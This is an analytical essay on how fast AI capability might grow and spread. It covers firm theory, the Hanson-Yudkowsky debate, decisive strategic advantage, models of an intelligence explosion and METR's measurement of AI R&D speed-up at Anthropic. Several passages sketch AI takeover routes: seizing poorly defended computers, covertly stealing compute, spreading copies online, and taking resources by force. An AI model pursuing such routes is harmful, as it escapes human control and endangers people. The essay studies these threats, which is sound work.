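Every large company uses central planning, so Hayek's argument can't show that it never works. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that workers change departments because a manager orders them to, not because a price changed. He argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Somebody has to find out the prices, then negotiate and write a contract for each deal, so it is often cheaper to hire people and tell them what to do.

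Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that planning has costs too. As a firm grows, each additional activity becomes more expensive to organise and managers make more mistakes, especially if the activities are far apart, very different from one another or subject to changing prices. The firm stops growing when doing something itself costs as much as buying it from someone else.

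AI would probably make large firms cheaper to manage, which is why Patel expects much bigger firms. But Coase noted that an invention can also make markets cheaper to use. The telephone, for example, would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of dealing with outsiders more than the cost of managing employees. AI agents that could find suppliers, compare offers and write contracts in seconds might have the same effect. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) treats the future structure of firms as an open question, which seems right while nobody knows which cost will fall faster.

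A firm also has a check that the planner of a whole economy would lack. A firm that makes its own screws badly can compare its costs with the market price and start buying them instead. If it doesn't, rivals can take its customers. Patel, following Branwen, thinks that even a very efficient AI firm would need this slower but unbiased test of profit and loss, or its plans might stop matching reality. So he doesn't think a single firm would inevitably take over the economy.

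A planner that would run a civilisation badly could still be dangerous, because it might be good at defeating other civilisations. Hayek and Coase asked how to produce what people want at the lowest cost. An AI or a government trying to overpower its rivals has a narrower aim and can accept a lot of waste. Britain and the United States both brought much of their economies under central direction during the Second World War, though neither relied on central planning in peacetime.

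### The UberTool objection

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a small project could pull so far ahead that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers use their tools to improve those same tools, keep the best results secret, and repeat the process until the company's costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

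His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. It was hard to imagine a better start for an UberTool. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

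Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* similarly argues that in innovation in general, most small gains come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories, so whatever gets used more tends to improve more. A secret project would miss out on many of these improvements.

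Yudkowsky replied that an UberTool would have to be on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He saw no reason why an innovation much larger than farming should have a smaller effect than farming did. He thought Engelbart failed where human brains succeeded because too little of what his team produced made the team better at producing more. A computer mouse helps a programmer work faster but doesn't make the programmer cleverer, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the intelligence that does the work. Whether that process would keep accelerating is a question for the theory of self-improvement.

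The two agreed more than this exchange suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap tends to grow when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when one victory makes the next easier. It tends to shrink when competitors share standards, depend on one another for supplies or can find out what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, suggesting for instance that an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet might be able to keep other AIs off them. But Hanson didn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier victories than human teams do.

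Engelbart's failure shows that an early lead in tools can come to nothing, but it is only one case, and people were always the slowest part of the system. It is much weaker evidence about a project whose researchers are themselves software. Hanson's point about users seems harder to answer. Even a million copies of a software researcher in one laboratory would not find out what goes wrong with a product in a Jakarta hospital until somebody tried it there.

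### Would it gain more by trading?

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written about self-improving AI, argued that a lone AI should not try to get ahead by itself. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, he assumed that about 30,000 researchers were improving models of intelligence at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. One person's share of that effort would improve the models by only 0.002% a year, and one human-level AI would do no better. Hall argued that the AI would be much better off working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware.

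Tomasik finds a broader form of Hall's point convincing. An AI that wanted to become a world power alone would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people (the world population when Tomasik wrote), with all their natural resources and machinery. Ambitious people usually specialise and sell their services, and an AI might do the same.

But an AI need not remain a single worker. By Hall's own figures, 30,000 human-level copies would match the entire research field, and a million would do more than 30 times as much. Someone would have to pay for the hardware to run them, however. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* reports that Hall expected AIs to have little left to spend on improving themselves after earning a living. This seems less of a constraint if a rich company or a government pays. An AI could also steal computing power, but it would have to avoid detection.

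Tomasik considers two ways an AI might gain power without trading for it. It might think of a strategy for world domination that has never occurred to a human, which he doubts, or spread copies of itself over the internet, which he takes more seriously. Even then, he notes, a good way to spread would be to become a useful product that people choose to install, in which case trade would come before any takeover.

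The economic theory of comparative advantage explains why even a vastly superior AI could gain from trading with people. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

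The theory is a poor guarantee of peace. In the same example, trade saves the AI 10 joules, but taking the person's 10,000 joules would let it make 2,000 hamburgers. Trade is the better choice only while seizing things is difficult or risky, or while the AI has some other reason not to seize them. Hall's argument is therefore strong when applied to a lone AI at about human level, but much weaker when applied to one that already has a decisive strategic advantage.

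### How a short lead could become decisive

An actor could gain such an advantage without a single leap in technology. Suppose two projects improve along the same smooth curve, with one three months behind the other. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, but about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks, because three months then allows six and a half doublings.

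| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Time lead equal to a 1.4-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks | About 90 times | 1 week |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, supported this idea with military history. He thought the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier at several points in the past 300 years. He gave Germany in 1939, for example, about a 90% chance against the world of 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years might matter as much as a 30-year lead did then. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

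The German example is doubtful, because the armies of 1939 depended on fuel, spare parts and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. But the point that military technology goes out of date faster when progress is faster doesn't depend on that example.

Kokotajlo also argued that one project could stay ahead even if the rest of the world produced more ideas in total, because the leader can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. It only has to keep more secrets than any rival. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but an AI company has far less to guard than a whole economy. Soviet spies got inside the American atomic bomb project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo added that investors or a parent company could support a project for years while it sold little.

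He later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This case, shown in the middle column of the table, assumes that each project speeds up because of its own earlier progress, so the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later.

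If the acceleration comes mostly from ideas available to everyone, both projects speed up on the same day, so a leader that is 1.4 times as capable stays about 1.4 times as capable. But its lead in time shrinks from three months to one week, as the last column shows. Kokotajlo concluded that, with shared progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

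So the danger depends heavily on where the progress comes from. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and dirty tricks. A commenter added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make a lead easier to keep than in earlier technological revolutions.

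A leader with a 90-fold advantage in research would still have to turn its ideas into weapons, influence or money, so its advantage in a war might not be as large. It might also choose not to use its advantage. Tomasik points out that the United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. He thinks a monopoly on superintelligence might last longer than the American nuclear monopoly did, even without an attack, because AI would make surveillance much more effective. Unlike a king with human generals, a ruler with AI servants could also reprogram them to obey.

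A public lead can be as short as seven weeks, as GPT-6 Astra's was in robot control, although a company's lead in unreleased models could be longer. If capability doubled every six months, a seven-week lead would make the leader about 20% more capable than the follower. If it doubled every two weeks, and the follower had to go through the same steps alone, the same lead would make the leader 11 times as capable.

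## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

A lead of a few weeks can be decisive only if capability starts to double within weeks. People who expect such speed usually do so because they think AI will do the research that improves AI. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

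The modern version can start with AI that is not yet cleverer than everybody. AI that helps AI researchers speeds up their work, so they produce better AI sooner. As the software becomes more efficient, a company can also run more copies of it on the same computers. But neither version justifies the word "unquestionably", because better designers also face a harder problem. Earlier designers have already made the easy improvements, so progress accelerates only if designers improve faster than the problem gets harder.

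### A model of the loop

Economists who study innovation describe this contest with a simple equation. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Then

speed at which *A* grows = *A* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *R* is research effort, and λ is the return to more of it. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The other exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time *A* doubles, the same effort produces about 24% less percentage growth.

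While people do the research, *R* grows only about as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, *R* rises with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| λ | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
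|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 months | 0.9 months | About 17 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 months | 10.4 months | About 61 months |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 23 months. This is hyperbolic growth. Real things, such as warships, grow this way only for a time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that nobody knows when frictions would start to slow such growth in AI research.

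Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. According to figures that Genewein and colleagues collected, the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year over the past decade, so a thousandfold gain used to take a little over six years. In the top row, it would take 17 months. Even in the bottom row, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the ten doublings together would take less time than they did at the old pace, although the tenth would take longer than doublings used to. So AI research could advance very quickly for several years without an intelligence explosion.

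### What the returns might be

Whether growth accelerates depends only on the ratio of λ to β. At a ratio of 1, growth stays steady because extra effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. People disagree about the ratio because it depends on how they count research effort, which includes both people and computers. In a rough calculation, if effort doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the ratio would be about 1.6, and the loop would accelerate once AI took over. If effort instead quadrupled each year, as the computation in the largest training runs did, and efficiency still tripled, the ratio would be about 0.8 and the loop would slow down.

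More careful estimates also fall on both sides of one. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, compared several kinds of software and put the value below one for a chess engine and above one for some other fields, with wide uncertainty. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In that range, progress could fade within a few doublings or keep accelerating.

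### Does the claim need stronger evidence?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires accelerating growth over a very long stretch, and that its defenders have not offered strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He thinks ideas get harder to find, a single slow step will hold back the rest, and chips and energy have physical limits. He also points out that large increases in computing power have often brought modest gains in performance. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly while the computing power they used grew exponentially.

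Thorstad's best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

In the growth model, however, the same figures give a ratio of λ to β of around five, because research effort had to double about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated steeply. It didn't, because the research depended on human engineers, whose thinking did not speed up as the chips improved.

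This is close to the defence that Yudkowsky gave in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return a mind gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and compared the process to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, and grows if it causes slightly more. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, that average was only 1.0006. He argued that the history of science shows the returns for researchers whose brains stay the same while their problems get harder. For the returns on better brains he looked to human evolution, where fairly steady selection kept improving brains, with no sign that each improvement took far longer than the last.

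Yudkowsky's reply refutes the simple argument that explosions are impossible because ideas get harder to find. It doesn't show that research on AI software will have returns as good as research on chips did, and human evolution is only one case. Thorstad's point about modest gains also still holds, since software that is a thousand times as efficient may be far less than a thousand times as intelligent. But the loop could continue even if each copy of the AI hardly improved, because a company could run a thousand times as many copies.

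Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, who wrote *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), object that machines have long helped to build machines. Computers design computers, and factories make parts for other factories. The economy as a whole has been improving itself for centuries without explosive growth, so they see AI research by AI as another stage of a familiar process.

One reply is that people have always remained the slow part. If machines did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be ten times as fast. At 99% it would be a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people would no longer limit the speed, though computers probably would. Tomasik and Vinding are right that there would be no sharp line, but even if automation advanced smoothly, the last few per cent could speed up research more than everything before it.

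### Can researchers outrun their computers?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so research depends on computing power as well as labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling labour without adding computing power makes progress only about 1.46 times as fast.

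In the top row of the earlier table, λ was 0.6. If AI multiplies only the labour, and labour counts for 55% of research effort, the effective λ falls to 0.33. That is below the β of 0.4, so the feedback loop now slows down, and ten doublings take about 38 months instead of 17.

Greenblatt's formula is also fairly generous, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computers. A stricter formula would treat the two more like drivers and cars, where extra drivers are useless once every car has one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test which was more accurate, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace computing power quite easily. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best AI models, they found instead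 that each input needed the other.

AI could ease the shortage by choosing experiments better, stopping bad ones earlier or learning more from small models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people and only computing power limits the pace. Progress could still be much faster than today's, which is also limited by people.

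### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Until 2026 these arguments rested mostly on analogies. That November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the most detailed measurement so far, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use.

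METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate comes partly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

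When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which would make the lower figure misleading. The scores also provide little evidence about work without a clear right answer, where Epoch's staff found the best models weakest.

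A pace of 1.9 means making roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. That puts Anthropic about a year ahead of its old trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so the result is evidence of acceleration but not of a jump. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that interpretation.

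METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports the idea that other factors contributed. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models came from a new kind of training, which can speed up progress without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

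Readers can't check METR's central judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers in both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That bears directly on the dispute about β, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

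Anthropic was more cautious in public than in its private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

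### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the research work itself by much more. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress in AI capabilities comes from better software and more training computation. Training computation kept growing at its old rate, so software had to provide all the acceleration. Cotra estimates that software had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* imply a similar figure. If hardware and spending together multiply computing power by 3.75 each year, and software triples the efficiency with which it is used, software would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall pace.

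Better software depends on experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so multiplying the speed of software progress by some factor requires multiplying the speed of labour by the square of that factor. To allow for uncertainty, she widens her range for software progress to two to three times as fast, which requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. Months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, perhaps to ten times.

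A tenfold speed-up is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days while the outside world lives through one. A company that multiplied its staff by ten would run into duplicated work and waiting, the same problems that keep λ below one.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from its internal models, which fits her estimate well. But people have often misjudged how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) later estimated that, with newer AI, programmers from the same group finished tasks in 18% less time and new recruits in 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. The true gain may have been larger, because people who expected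 AI to help a lot were less willing to join an experiment that sometimes forbade it.

Estimates for Anthropic differed just as widely in the spring of 2026. The average in an April staff survey was four times, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* gives a low-confidence guess that people worked only about 1.55 times faster, and notes that AI companies' staff have a long history of believing that the next model changes everything. The November measurement makes the higher figures more credible because it starts from test scores instead of impressions. But Cotra's tenfold figure still depends on the assumption that nearly all the acceleration came from labour.

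Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, with light human supervision. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) gives the share in March as 1%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but there is little doubt that the share rose. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and the remaining work had continued at its old pace, the whole would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up must therefore come from AI helping people with research that they still lead.

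METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Judgement is probably the hardest part to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

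In a public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would take one person about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they contributed little. But by METR's estimate, the same money would have bought only about a 4% improvement from people.

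AI progress is becoming harder to measure. Models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's tests, which leaves little room to show further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also improving quickly while becoming harder to measure.

### Is the speed-up feeding on itself?

The pace of progress has doubled once and could now level off, but the AI Futures Project thinks it will keep rising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures and attributed to AI 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9 times its historical rate. By that estimate, AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.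 One of their calculations also assumes that the speed-up from AI alone was 1.2 times in May. If both numbers are right, AI's contribution more than tripled in six months, from 20% extra speed to 70%.

That would be strong evidence of compounding, but both numbers are uncertain, and two data points can't show whether the acceleration will continue.

Davidson, whose four-year takeoff model is described in the opening section, separates the loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He says in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the first link was much stronger than he had expected, since a moderate improvement in the models greatly increased useful labour. He raised his estimate of the third link only a little, because he thinks most of the acceleration came from added labour.

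A shortage of computing power might break the second link. Some economists expected that extra labour would achieve little unless computing power grew faster too. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules out their strongest claims, because labour accelerated and computing power did not. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later, especially if some improvements work only in very large models and so can't be found by testing small ones.

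Tadepalli disputes the premise because METR ruled out faster growth only in the computation used to train models, and a company also uses computers for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, each experiment became more valuable, so the company had a strong incentive to give them more computers. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress requires labour to become about 7.4 times as fast if experimental computing power stays on its old path, but only three times as fast if that computing power also triples.

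Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half. For example, if AI's labour accounts for only 55% of what METR credited to AI, its share of the total drops from 80% to 44%. This conclusion assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments because it had reason to, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it did. If it expanded them a great deal, the doubled pace is much weaker evidence that AI labour can overcome a shortage of computers, and the loop would need a growing supply of chips and money to continue.

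Davidson thinks the evidence moderately favours an intelligence explosion but "still could go either way". He is more confident that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had believed. Even if progress then stopped accelerating, he expects it to be two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than society can handle.

### Millions of researchers, or a problem that keeps growing

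In September 2026 more than twenty researchers warned governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their paper, which the University of Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy published and Stan summarises, they think automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They also think one leading developer could eventually run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. As part of their evidence, they cite Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research and of its approved code. The code share rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

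They wrote in a personal capacity, and several of them build these systems. Their work gives them knowledge that outsiders lack, and METR's later findings fit what they described. Their work also gives some of them an interest in people believing that the technology is powerful, although they called for more government oversight, which makes a promotional motive less likely.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued the opposite in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). He pointed out that companies such as Intel already use thousands of clever people and powerful computers to design better computers, without pulling far ahead of everyone else. He also argued that the difficulty of building a mind may rise much faster than the mind's intelligence. If it rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design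 one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Developers build on what they already have, but that calculation treats each design as a new project. In the growth model, difficulty that rises with the square corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 2. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so a workforce of millions would make rapid progress at first and then very slow progress. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 256 years.

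Naam's conclusion follows if difficulty rises that steeply, but it hasn't for AI software. If it had, developers would have had to increase their research effort ninefold every year for a decade to triple efficiency each year. Even the computation used in the largest training runs grew only about fourfold a year. The returns could still get worse later, and a ratio of 0.5 is within the range that Davidson and Houlden considered plausible.

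The code figure in the warning is weaker evidence than it may appear, because writing code is only one part of research. Once AI writes nearly all the code, further gains have to come from choosing and interpreting experiments and waiting less for results. The growth in research that Claude leads is more relevant, because that research includes some of those steps.

### Four ways past human level

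An intelligence explosion is also only one route from AGI to much more capable AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four, which could all happen together:

- Developers make AGI larger and give it more computing power.
- Somebody finds a new basic method, as Byrnes expects.
- Large groups of AIs become more capable than any of their members.
- AI improves the research that produces AI.

They reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system more capable than large organisations of people. That level could be reached without the fourth route, because the ordinary trend is so steep. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together and rounded down, these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If the trend continued uninterrupted until the end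 of the decade, effective computing power would be a thousand times today's.

Any of these factors could slow. Investment can't grow 2.5 times a year indefinitely. Developers may run short of good training data, though AI systems might produce more by practising in simulations or in the real world. Better models may need so much more computing power that they use up the gains. And if each step in ability takes ten times the computing power of the last, exponential growth in computing power brings only steady progress in ability. To keep accelerating, AI that improves AI would have to overcome these limits as well as the difficulty of finding ideas.

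Genewein and colleagues consider continued acceleration possible but very uncertain. If it happens, they think a series of transformative changes, as breakthroughs arrive in one field after another, is more likely than a single step when AGI appears. Some of these changes would not require better AI, only lower running costs. If the cost of running a given AI workload fell to a quarter each year, work that takes a billion dollars of computing power today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

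## How fast could new capability change the world?

Even if superhuman thinking were very cheap, it would change daily life only as fast as people or machines could act on it. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. But many people who work on AI expect superintelligence to transform the world very shortly after it arrives, as Dan Williams (2026) describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. They have to explain why its effects would come so much faster.

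### The slowest step

Speeding up part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. Computer engineers calculate the effect with a formula known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and *s* is how many times as fast they become. If steps that took 90% of the time run 1,000 times as fast, the bottom of the fraction is 0.1 + 0.0009, so the whole process runs just under 10 times as fast.

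Suppose an engineering project takes 100 weeks. Ninety go into design and analysis, which an AI could do, and ten into physical tests.

| What changes | Design and analysis | Tests | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 5.3 times |
| Thinking 1,000 times as fast | 15 hours | 10 weeks | 9.9 times |
| Thinking a million times as fast | 54 seconds | 10 weeks | 10 times |
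| Thinking 1,000 times as fast, tests 5 times as fast | 15 hours | 2 weeks | 48 times |

Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up would be enormous progress in AI, but it would save this project only 15 hours, far less than cutting the tests to two weeks would save.

The last row shows the usual reply to the formula, which is that a very capable AI could change the tests. It might replace some with simulations, run others in parallel, or drop one after finding that it had never affected a decision.

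Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this reply, although they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In medicine, for example, some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. They think this answer is correct but that people wrongly end the discussion there. They would go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

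How much time a redesign can save depends on why a step is slow. A committee that meets once a month could meet every day, but a trial of whether a drug prevents strokes over five years has to last about five years, unless somebody finds an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

The formula also gives only the time for one project, and many projects can run at once. When they do, a fixed delay only postpones a jump, while a shortage of capacity spreads it out. Suppose that in 2030 AI designs as many promising drugs as people used to design in twenty years, and that each drug needs six years of trials. If there are enough laboratories and volunteers to test them all at once, twenty years' worth of new drugs reaches patients in 2036. If there is only room for twice as many trials as before, the same drugs arrive at twice the old rate from 2036 to 2045.

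### Forty years to electrify a factory

Steam and electricity are the standard examples of slow change. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

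Inventors developed the electric dynamo in the 1870s, but factories needed almost half a century to reorganise around it, according to a study by the economist Paul David that DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. Owners had to invest in new layouts, new skills and new ways of doing business. Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* gives some of David's figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age for their share to reach half.

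Manufacturing productivity growth then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s. In this precedent, a fairly quick change followed a long wait, once enough factories had reorganised.

Unlike the dynamo, AI reaches companies through computers and connections they already have, and it can help plan the reorganisation. It can't make staff, customers and regulators agree to the plan, although it might help persuade them.

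### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument for slow change. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" here does not mean minor.

In one account, AI changes the world in three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention need not speed up adoption.

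The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes much of their evidence but disputes what it shows. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

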